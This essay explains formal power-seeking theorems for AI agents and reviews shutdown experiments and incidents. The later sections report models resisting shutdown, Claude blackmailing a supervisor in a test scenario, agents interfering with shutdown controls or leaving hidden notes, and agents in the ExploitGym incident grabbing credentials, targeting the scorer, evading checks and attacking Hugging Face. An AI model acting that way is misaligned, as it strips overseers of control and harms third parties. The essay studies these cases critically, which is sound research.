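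Edouard Harris explored the middle ground by simulation in a series of posts, with help from Simon Suo. The second post, *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, puts a "human" and an "AI" on a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 possible combined positions. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while alone on the grid. The AI then learns its best policies against that human, whose policies stay fixed. Harris chose this order because he expects a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. Each agent's POWER is its average result over many pairs of reward functions.

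When the human and the AI always had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every position, and the human did better when the AI stood in the centre, where it had the most options. Harris then made the reward functions independent. The human now had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI stood in a corner, and the more options the AI had, the worse the human's position was. Their POWER conflicted even though their goals were unrelated rather than opposed. In the third post, Harris used a more complicated grid and barred the two from occupying the same cell, and the effect became stronger.

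Harris's result is the most direct evidence that more POWER for a machine can mean less POWER for a person, even if the machine has no hostile goal. But some of the effect comes from the set-up. The rewards depend on both agents' positions together, so each agent cares where the other stands. If each cared only about its own cell and they could share cells, neither could affect the other's POWER. The human also learns as if the AI did not exist and never responds to it, which guarantees that the AI dominates. The result fits a world in which people and machines keep affecting things the other cares about and the machines adapt much faster. The model is of little use for understanding a contest between rough equals.

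*Empowerment*, a related measure, is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a simple deterministic world, it amounts to counting the states the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, and one that maximised it was helpful. But having an AI increase people's options instead of its own does not necessarily make it safe. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested assistants of this kind in grid worlds with several people. An assistant that optimised one person's empowerment could significantly reduce another person's influence on the environment, even though it was not seeking power for itself.

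### Taking POWER-raising actions and wanting power

Readers also take "optimal policies tend to seek POWER" to mean "the agent wants power". Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking only by comparing actions according to the expected POWER of the states they lead to. The definition doesn't involve the agent's reasons, and an optimal agent never needs to calculate its POWER.

Suppose that in the environment with two rooms, the reward function is 1 in R1 and 0 everywhere else. The agent goes right and stays in R1. Going right counts as POWER-seeking compared with going left, because the right room has two places to stay. Removing R2 lowers the POWER of the right room's entrance from 2/3 to 1/2, which is below that of the left room's entrance, so going right no longer counts as POWER-seeking. But the agent still goes right to reach R1. It never had any use for R2, which mattered only to an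 observer who didn't know the agent's goal and so averaged over many goals.

"Tends to take POWER-raising actions" therefore describes a large collection of possible goals, while "wants power" describes one system's motives and implies much more about its behaviour. A system that wanted power would go out of its way to get it, and might keep collecting it after its goal was secure. An optimal agent often does not go out of its way to get power, as in Turner's example of trade school and college. Turner has since objected to similar motivational language about training. In a note on the web version of his post with Stavrianos, he rejects the idea that rewards "incentivize" behaviour.

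The stronger description is nearly right for one kind of agent. Suppose a household robot doesn't yet know its next task but will learn it before it has to act. The expected value of its present situation is then the average, over the possible tasks, of how well it could do, which is what POWER measures. This robot has a reason to keep its options open, but its owner sets the tasks, so the options serve her. If one possible instruction is to switch itself off, the robot also has a reason to keep that option open.

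## Whether results about optimal policies apply to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, summed up the theorems of 2021 and 2022 by writing that "most reward functions incentivize reinforcement learning agents to take power-seeking actions". Reinforcement learning agents are trained systems, but the 2021 theorems are about optimal policies. The summary is accurate if "incentivize" only means "make optimal", but it is a misreading if it means that training with most reward functions produces agents that take such actions. Krakovna and Kramar warn against that second reading in their next sentence, but people who quote only the summary leave out the warning.

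In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. He argues that the vast majority of objective functions "will assign higher score to plans which avoid shutdown", and that an AI smarter than any human would prepare for attempts to turn it off. The first claim is close to what the theorems prove. The second relies on his explicit assumption that people have built superhumanly intelligent agents that optimise an objective, whether people specified it or the agents learned it. The theorems don't show that training produces such agents.

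Training can fail to produce an optimal policy because the agent lacks skill or because it is good at pursuing something other than the reward function. An agent can have either problem without the other. For example, a weak chess program may always play to win, while the agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests was skilled at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Plans that a limited agent can't find

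POWER counts plans that a limited agent could never find, such as buying the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five final states. Two of them are practically impossible to find, and this affects which way the agent goes at the start.

If the agent goes left, it can easily reach either of two final states. If it goes right, nearly every action leads to the same final state, and only one action leads to each of the other two. The table compares an optimal agent with one that has found only the three easily reached states, assuming that each final state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and that only average reward matters.

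| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Final states that exist | 2 | 3 |
| Final states that the limited agent can find | 2 | 1 |
| Average result for an optimal agent (POWER) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average result for the limited agent | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| How often an optimal agent goes this way | 40% | 60% |
| How often the limited agent goes this way | 67% | 33% |

Going right seeks more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions, but the limited agent usually goes left. The theorem about optimal policies is correct, but applying it to this agent gives the wrong prediction. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER for limited agents ranks the two directions correctly, but they don't prove a version of their theorems for it.

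The gap between optimal and trained agents matters more for shutdown when shutdown is harder to avoid. Even a mediocre agent can avoid shutdown if it only has to ignore a button. But if the agent must carry out a long and exact series of steps, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, the optimal policy for many reward functions might include those steps while no trained agent comes close to finding them. This protection is temporary, because the agent's ability to reach its options grows as it learns, even if the environment stays the same.

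### Reward as a training signal

Even a very skilled agent may not be trying to maximise reward. Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the target that a trained agent optimises. In Turner and Tadepalli's summary, capable reinforcement learning algorithms do not necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimising the reward function. The algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, which affects how the network behaves in new situations but does not guarantee that it will pursue reward there.

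The argument is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In its simplest form, the adjustment after an action is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,G\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s)$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. $\pi_w(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the reward that followed, and $\eta$ sets how fast the network learns. The gradient $\nabla_w$ gives the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the reward only multiplies that change.

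Suppose a tiny network has one weight, $w$, and presses the left of two buttons with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. The weight starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. If the network presses left and receives a reward of 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 10 would have raised the weight to 5 and the probability to 99%. After training, the network still has its weight but no copy of the reward function. If it never pressed the right button during training, the result would be the same whether the reward for that button was 0 or 1,000.

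Two reward functions that assign the same rewards to everything an agent encounters in training will produce the same agent, even if their optimal policies are opposites. So an agent trained with a reward function that makes avoiding shutdown optimal will not necessarily avoid shutdown.

Turner claims only that training doesn't ensure that a network represents reward and plans to get it, so some networks may do so. His argument also doesn't apply to a program that searches through possible futures and scores them with the reward function, because that program does optimise reward. Even where the argument holds, trained agents may be unsafe, because an agent that ignores reward may have another goal that makes shutdown a bad outcome for it.

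### Retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and study how rearranging the inputs to an agent's decision procedure changes its choices. In their introductory example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six possible utility functions, each assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in a different order. For each one, the table shows which outcome a utility maximiser and a utility minimiser pick, and the chance that Pac-Man survives under two looser procedures. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent can pick any outcome, with a probability that rises exponentially with the outcome's utility.

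| Ghost / cherry / apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Satisficer survives | Boltzmann agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 / 0 | ghost | apple | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10 / 0 / 5 | ghost | cherry | 50% | 0.7% |
| 5 / 10 / 0 | cherry | apple | 50% | 99.3% |
| 5 / 0 / 10 | apple | cherry | 50% | 99.3% |
| 0 / 10 / 5 | cherry | ghost | 100% | almost 100% |
| 0 / 5 / 10 | apple | ghost | 100% | almost 100% |

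The maximiser survives in four of the six versions. Each version that favours death turns into two that favour survival, one by swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry and the other by swapping those of the ghost and the apple. An agent that always chooses the worst outcome also survives in four versions, so the result doesn't depend on choosing well. The satisficer favours survival in two versions and is indifferent in four. (Turner and Tadepalli's caption claims a strict majority of two-thirds for all four procedures, which is a slip in the satisficer's case, though their theorem still holds because ties don't count.)

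These procedures share a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a procedure ends in one of the outcomes in set $A$ when its input parameter is $\theta$, which might be a utility function or the reward function used in training. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single swap, $\phi$, such that for every $\theta$

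$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Whenever the procedure favours $A$, applying the swap to its input makes it favour $B$. So, by the same counting as in the 2021 theorems, every orbit has at least as many members for which the procedure favours $B$ as members for which it favours $A$.

The stronger theorem uses $n$ different swaps. Suppose that each swap turns every input that favours $A$ into a permissible input that favours $B$, and that no two swaps ever produce the same result. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many inputs favour $B$ as favour $A$. For the maximiser in Pac-Man, $n$ is 2.

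This result shows that many suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one, which the 2021 paper left open. For the environment with two rooms and Off, the guaranteed share of each orbit rises from half to three-quarters. In Thorstad's orbit, 1,210 members favour avoiding shutdown and 321 favour shutdown, a ratio of about 3.8 to 1, which is above the new theorem's minimum of 3 to 1. With a million suitable swaps, at most about one reward function in a million favours the smaller set.

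The theorem doesn't apply to some procedures, such as Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" one, which chooses the ghost whatever its input is. No swap changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable, and it dies for every utility function. But a procedure that ignores its input and picks one of the three outcomes at random does count as retargetable, because it is no more likely to choose death than either other outcome. So does one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. The parameter therefore needn't be a goal, and a procedure can satisfy the theorem's conditions without pursuing anything.

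Turner and Tadepalli prove the multiple-swap result for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including one that draws a few options at random and takes the best. The result still requires an exact symmetry, in that the larger set of options must contain $n$ copies of the smaller one. These procedures also don't have to learn how to bring about the outcomes they choose, whereas a trained agent does.

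When the theorem is applied to training, the procedure is a whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces an agent, with some randomness. "Most" now refers to the number of reward functions for which this process tends to produce agents that end up in the larger set. The theorem describes a family of training runs and implies nothing about any single agent. Suppose a company trains one agent with one reward function, and the agent accepts shutdown every time. This is consistent with the theorem even if $n$ is 1,000. The theorem would only imply that at least 1,000 rearranged versions of that reward function would have led the same process to favour the larger set. Predicting what the company's agent will do requires a further premise about how the company chose its reward function, and counting all the versions equally is a substantial assumption.

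Retargetability also helps developers. If a process can produce either kind of agent depending on its input, a developer who finds the right input can get the agent they want. The stubborn procedure doesn't give them that choice. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results aren't concerning if the agent's goals match human interests, but add that nobody yet knows how to ensure this for highly intelligent agents.

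### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's most detailed example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is very hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. They consider whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge to show that the behaviour its theorem implies depends on what is being retargeted. The player has five possible first actions, and we can suppose that it dies unless it climbs down the ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over first actions will usually pick one of the other four and die, while one that is retargetable over where the player ends up will usually climb down and live. Showing that a training process is retargetable therefore doesn't help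 until one knows what it is retargetable over.

For first actions, they analyse a simple learning algorithm in full. It tries one action at a time for 100 trials, mostly repeats the one that has paid best, and explores with some small probability $\varepsilon$. It learns to pick the best action with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}$$

This probability is 99% if the algorithm explores 20% of the time, but it is only guaranteed to be at least 22% if the algorithm explores 1% of the time. The proof that at least four times as many reward functions favour the other four actions treats the probability as almost 1, so it requires enough exploration.

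To answer the question about the room, Turner and Tadepalli first consider an ideal agent that always reaches the final screen with the highest reward. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If, for example, 100 were possible inside and 50,000 outside, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour leaving as staying. But this counts reward functions that assign an arbitrary number to every screen, and Turner and Tadepalli concede that most of these would look like random noise to a person.

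They then switch to reward functions that a designer might actually write, which give a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet. The first room contains only a key, and the other three kinds of item are elsewhere. For an ideal agent, at least three times as many ways of assigning these values favour leaving the room as favour staying.

Real learning algorithms have to find the items before they can learn from item rewards. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, scored zero on this game, which implies that it never picked up even the first key. Any reward function based on items would therefore have given it no reward and produced the same agent. That agent always stays in the first room, and swapping item values can't change this because, like the network that never pressed the right button, it can't respond to a reward it never receives.

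Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword. If the agent stays in the first room, it must value the key above the sword. Swapping the two values makes the sword worth more, so the agent leaves to get it. This argument assumes that the values are positive and all different, and that the agent will fetch the sword whenever the sword is worth more. If every value were 0, no swap would change anything, and they expect the agent would stay in the first room. They infer DQN's behaviour from published scores and argue that Go-Explore, a stronger algorithm, is "probably" more retargetable. They don't report training any agents themselves.

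"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm has to be able to learn many different tasks. It argues that training agents in 2022 was safe because those agents couldn't learn to complete a task by staying on against their designers' wishes. Once this changes, it predicts, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world". The link between usefulness and retargetability is plausible for the tasks that developers want done, but it is less clear that it extends to accepting or avoiding shutdown, because developers may want an agent to accept shutdown during every task.

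### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar address the question of what a trained agent aims at more directly. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, represented as a reward function, which may not be the one the designers used. The agent's behaviour in training limits this goal to a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training.

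In the game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. The goals consistent with its training therefore include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and we can't distinguish these goals from its behaviour in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still played competently, but it pursued a goal its designers had not intended.

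Krakovna and Kramar then put such an agent in a state that it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to other new states, some of which the agent can keep returning to. Training put no limits on the rewards of these states, so swapping their rewards produces another goal consistent with training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal and the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, shutdown must have a higher reward than each state the agent could have kept returning to. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any such state therefore makes it optimal to avoid shutdown. With $n$ such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown, counting ties. For $n=20$, this is about 95%.

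The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and a reward function can represent it. A system with a collection of habits and no overall goal would not qualify.
- The agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned. Krakovna and Kramar leave this out of their closing list of assumptions, but their definitions require it.
- Training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. The CoinRun agents, which all had the same habit of running to the end, hint that training may favour some kinds of goal over others.
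- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high. For a state that takes ten steps to reach, and in which the agent can then stay forever, it has to be above about 0.82.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state that it visited in training. Shutdown itself must therefore be new to it.

The last assumption excludes the most obvious precaution, which is training the agent to accept shutdown. If developers repeatedly switched an agent off during training and rewarded it for complying, training would constrain the rewards for being off, and the proof would no longer hold. The theorem applies to agents that face a shutdown decision completely unlike anything in their training.

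In the 2021 theorems, an agent that is off keeps collecting Off's reward at every step. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, it collects that reward only once, while an agent that stays on keeps collecting rewards. The assumption that rewards can't be negative therefore always favors staying on in their model. The table gives the probability that shutdown is optimal if the discount rate is 0.9, the agent can reach any of the other states in one step and stay there, and all rewards are independent and uniform.

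| Range of rewards | One other place to stay | Ten other places to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5% | almost 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| −1 to 0 | 95% | 62% |
| Any of these, if Off pays at every step | 50% | 9% |

If an agent receives a penalty in every state where it keeps running, shutdown is usually optimal because it ends the penalties. The guarantee that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown then fails, even if the agent has ten states it could stay in. Designers often set up rewards this way, penalizing every step so that the agent finishes quickly. The guarantee is more robust if rewards can be positive or negative and the agent has many options, since at least one of them is then likely to be worth staying on for.

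Krakovna and Kramar's model improves on earlier work by no longer requiring the agent to adopt the designers' reward function. But it brings back the assumption of optimal behaviour, which Turner and Tadepalli had dropped. The proof relies on this assumption to infer that an agent that chooses to shut down values being off more than the alternatives. An agent that shut down by mistake might make the same mistake however the rewards were swapped.

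### Whether more training closes the gap

Turner and colleagues replied to the objection about skill that reinforcement learning aims at optimal policies. This implies that their results should describe trained agents better as training improves. Turner and Tadepalli turn this into a conjecture. If a procedure converges, as it runs for longer, to one for which most inputs favour the larger set, they expect that under mild conditions most inputs will also favour the larger set after some finite running time.

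Their example is value iteration, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each state and improves the estimates in rounds until they approach the true values. A robot might use it to choose between switching itself off for a reward of 0.5 per step and walking for ten steps to a job with a reward of 1 per step, with a discount rate of 0.99. If all the estimates start at 0, the robot prefers to switch off after each of the first 18 rounds and prefers the job from the 19th round on. A test after ten rounds would suggest that the robot accepts shutdown, but more computation would reverse that result without any change to its reward function.

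This is a good reason not to take comfort in the limited skill of current agents. However, it applies only to the reward function the algorithm is optimizing, in the states it updates. Value iteration updates every state in every round, while a large network learns from the situations it encounters, and further training brings it closer to the optimum in those situations. More practice would have made the CoinRun agent better at running to the end of the level, and it could have reached a perfect score in training without learning to look for the coin.

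If the agent faces shutdown decisions in training, more training pushes it towards whatever is optimal for the designers' own reward function, so what is optimal for most other reward functions is irrelevant. If the agent never faces such decisions in training, training doesn't directly push those decisions towards optimality, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Krakovna and Kramar's model covers this second case, but only under their assumptions about which goals training produces.

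### What a test would have to measure

Retargetability concerns what would have happened with different inputs, so testing it requires training more than one agent. An experimenter would have to choose two sets of outcomes, such as "the operators switched the agent off" and "the agent prevented them from doing so", and a set of reward functions that make sense to rearrange. They would also need many training runs for each reward function, because the definition uses the probability of each outcome and training is partly random.

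A manageable first experiment would rearrange item values like those in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Four different values have 24 arrangements, so 20 runs for each would mean training 480 agents. With 20 runs, an estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only large differences. The key test is whether the same swap reliably turns arrangements that usually lead to shutdown into ones that avoid it. If it does, the theorem gives the minimum majority in each orbit. If some arrangements behave like the stubborn procedure, the theorem doesn't apply, even if most of the agents avoid shutdown.

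The experimenter would also have to check that the swaps change where agents end up, not just which button they press first. Otherwise the result could point in the wrong direction, as it does for the player on the ladder.

Krakovna and Kramar's model makes a different prediction, which can be tested with only one reward function. An experimenter could train many agents on it, changing only the random starting weights, and then give them all a shutdown decision in an unfamiliar environment. If the model is right, the share that avoid shutdown should rise as the experimenter adds places where an agent could stay. The experimenter should also vary whether the agents experienced shutdown in training, since the model applies only to those that did not.

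Experiments that test whether a single trained language model resists shutdown give direct evidence about that model, but they can't show what the same training process would have produced with a different reward function. Training a large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so evidence on retargetability will probably have to come from small agents, and it would still be unclear whether it carries over to large ones.

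## What experiments and incidents show about trained systems

Most shutdown experiments give a finished language model a task, tell it partway through that it is about to be shut down, and record what it does. Writers often connect the results with the theory. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), researchers have discussed language models' tendency to avoid shutdown as a case of instrumental convergence, because a model can't finish its task once it is off. That may describe the behaviour well, but it doesn't yet connect it to the theorems, which compare what would happen under many different goals.

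### Interrupting a model in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment is by Palisade Research, which first reported it in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the three most capable models, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

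Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut their rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time under a clearer instruction, and its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that unclear instructions explain much of this. The team built a similar environment in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing. It ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

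| Version of the experiment | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same clear statement, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

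The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as failure, even a brief look around first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs. Even if a model complied in a thousand runs in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

This is good evidence that the behaviour depended on how the models weighed two instructions against each other. It is weaker evidence about the role of ambiguity, since the new wording both put shutdown first and explained how to comply. A firm enough order might also override a real preference for staying on. When the team tried Palisade's clarified prompts, they worked less well than the team's own. Google DeepMind concluded that the environment was too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for self-preservation, and did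 not claim to have ruled one out.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence and that explicit instructions had merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the "narrow" kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model is doing. In the general kind, training leaves the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task, and the researcher saw no good evidence of that here. The reader answered that the argument had always required only the narrow kind, since a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

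The experiment doesn't test the theorems' claim about "most" goals. The experimenters assigned one goal and set things up so that shutdown would prevent the agent from achieving it. An agent pursuing that goal has a reason to stay on, and Omohundro's chess robot example is enough to explain why. In the version where shutdown comes after the task, an agent that cares only about the task loses nothing by being shut down.

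### Threats, shortcuts and everyday work

In Thorstad's account of Anthropic's 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a leading model can behave this way, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen at work, because the scenario combined a threat of replacement with an obvious means of blackmail. Models also leaked information in related scenarios, and their behaviour changed when the researchers varied whether the situation looked like a test.

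*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid dramatic scenarios by testing models on seven routine computer tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, an agent had to finish some analyses before its machine went offline, and it could either request an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs.

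The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Stressing that success was critical made little difference. When the researchers blocked the approved route, the rate was 15.7 percentage points above the baseline, or 33 more runs out of 210. So these agents broke the rules mostly when they could not finish otherwise. This fits an agent pursuing its assigned task better than one generally seeking resources or survival. Some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, are only loosely related to the standard list of convergent goals.

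The newest comparison, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers seven models and 63,000 tests. It inserted requests to stop into recorded software work and counted postponing, refusing or carrying on as non-compliance. The agents could first check whether a request carried their operator's valid signature. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% in recordings from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark (fixing bugs), 3.6% in those from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark (command-line tasks) and 1.4% in those from SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions. A smaller experiment removed the signature check, and another hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read.

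| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Same, without signature check | Fake requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
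| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored genuine requests that they had no way to check, but they almost never followed fake ones. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore probably caution about forged instructions. That caution can't explain all of it, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed the signature. These make up roughly 175 of 21,000 responses.

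A separate AI model sorted the reasons the agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 26%. In another 19%, they agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion over the menu than resistance. The labels are based on what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

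The tests have other limits. Biyani and colleagues point out that they measure compliance once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that the agents received in their instructions, and no goals that training might have instilled. Many of the tests were easy to recognise. AI judges gave the benchmark transcripts an average probability of at least 95% of being evaluations, compared with 79% for SWE-chat. (Transcripts of real use scored 81%.)

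### One model at sixteen stages of training

Measuring the effect of training requires comparing models that differ only in their training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 test items to sixteen saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The items asked about situations such as evading shutdown, copying oneself or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether each answer contained the corresponding reasoning.

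The judge flagged 19 of the 76 answers after the model had learned from example answers, and 29 after further training on people's preferences between answers. The last phase was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The count rose to 35 early in this phase and fell to 9 in the final model. The overall fall from 19 to 9 was statistically significant. The peak of 35 is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the items at that point.

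By contrast, an earlier study by Perez and colleagues (2023) found that more reinforcement learning from human feedback increased the preference for avoiding shutdown that models expressed in questionnaires, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, rewards and tests. Together they are evidence against any simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes a model more (or less) inclined to seek survival and resources.

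Neither result tests the theorems. OLMo's developers trained it with one set of rewards, and nobody knows what it would have done with others. Both studies also measured only written answers, and Alparslan and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and recorded reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief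 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Unintended flaws in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for another way to pass. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score them, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

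This partly resembles instrumental convergence, since agents with a narrow assigned goal collected access, credentials and allies because these might help. Self-preservation is a poor fit, though, because some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One agent with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This could still be goal-directed behaviour, since an agent that already expects to fail has little to lose by stopping. But other agents gave help that did nothing for their own tasks. The theorems compare one agent's options and don't predict that it will give them up for its peers. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behaviour.

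The agents cared about their score, but this doesn't show that they had learned to pursue reward itself. The task description had told them that the way they solved the task would count, and they even took steps to evade a check on their methods that OpenAI wasn't running. An agent can try to pass a test described in its instructions without having a lasting goal of maximising reward.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the classification. The investigators had no time to inspect it in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, also powered about 5% of the agents. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which is the question that matters most for the theorems. The Decoder reported that METR had already urged AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

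### Four explanations of the same behaviour

When a model fails to stop, at least four things could be responsible, and more than one may be at work in the same run:

- Imitation of text. Models learn from human writing, which includes stories about machines that refuse to die, and a dramatic scenario may prompt a model to continue the story. If so, changing the names and the genre should change the behaviour even when the incentives stay the same.
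- Pursuit of the assigned task. The model stays on because it has work to finish. It should then stop willingly once the work is done, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all did in Google DeepMind's experiment.
- Ambiguous instructions. The model can't tell which instruction comes first or whether a request is genuine. Clearer priorities or a signature check should help, and in most cases they did.
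- A stable goal. Training has left the model with an aim of its own that shutdown would frustrate. It should then resist across different tasks and wordings, including when it has no unfinished work.

The experiments best support the second and third explanations, pursuit of the task and ambiguity, though ambiguity alone doesn't explain Grok 4's persistence after clear instructions or the refusals after a confirmed signature. None of the experiments isolates a stable goal, which Krakovna and Kramar's result about training-compatible goals assumes the agent has learned.

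### Two errors about what the evidence shows

One error is to cite shutdown avoidance in a test as confirmation of a theorem. The theorems are proved mathematically, so they need no experimental confirmation. An experiment can only show that a particular system meets their conditions, and the experiments described here didn't check them. Palisade's researchers did not vary the models' goals or establish that the training was retargetable, meaning that rearranging its rewards would have switched the outcome. Resisting in 95% of runs with one goal is also different from resisting under 95% of goals, because the repeated runs test only one member of an orbit. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also requires that shutdown be unlike anything in training, and a language model has almost certainly met instructions to stop.

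The opposite error is to treat a system's compliance as a refutation of the theorems. An agent that always accepts shutdown is consistent with them, and compliance in one setting may not carry over to another. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never failed to comply when it could check signatures, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it couldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed at most 0.3% of the stop requests that it could check, yet instances of the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

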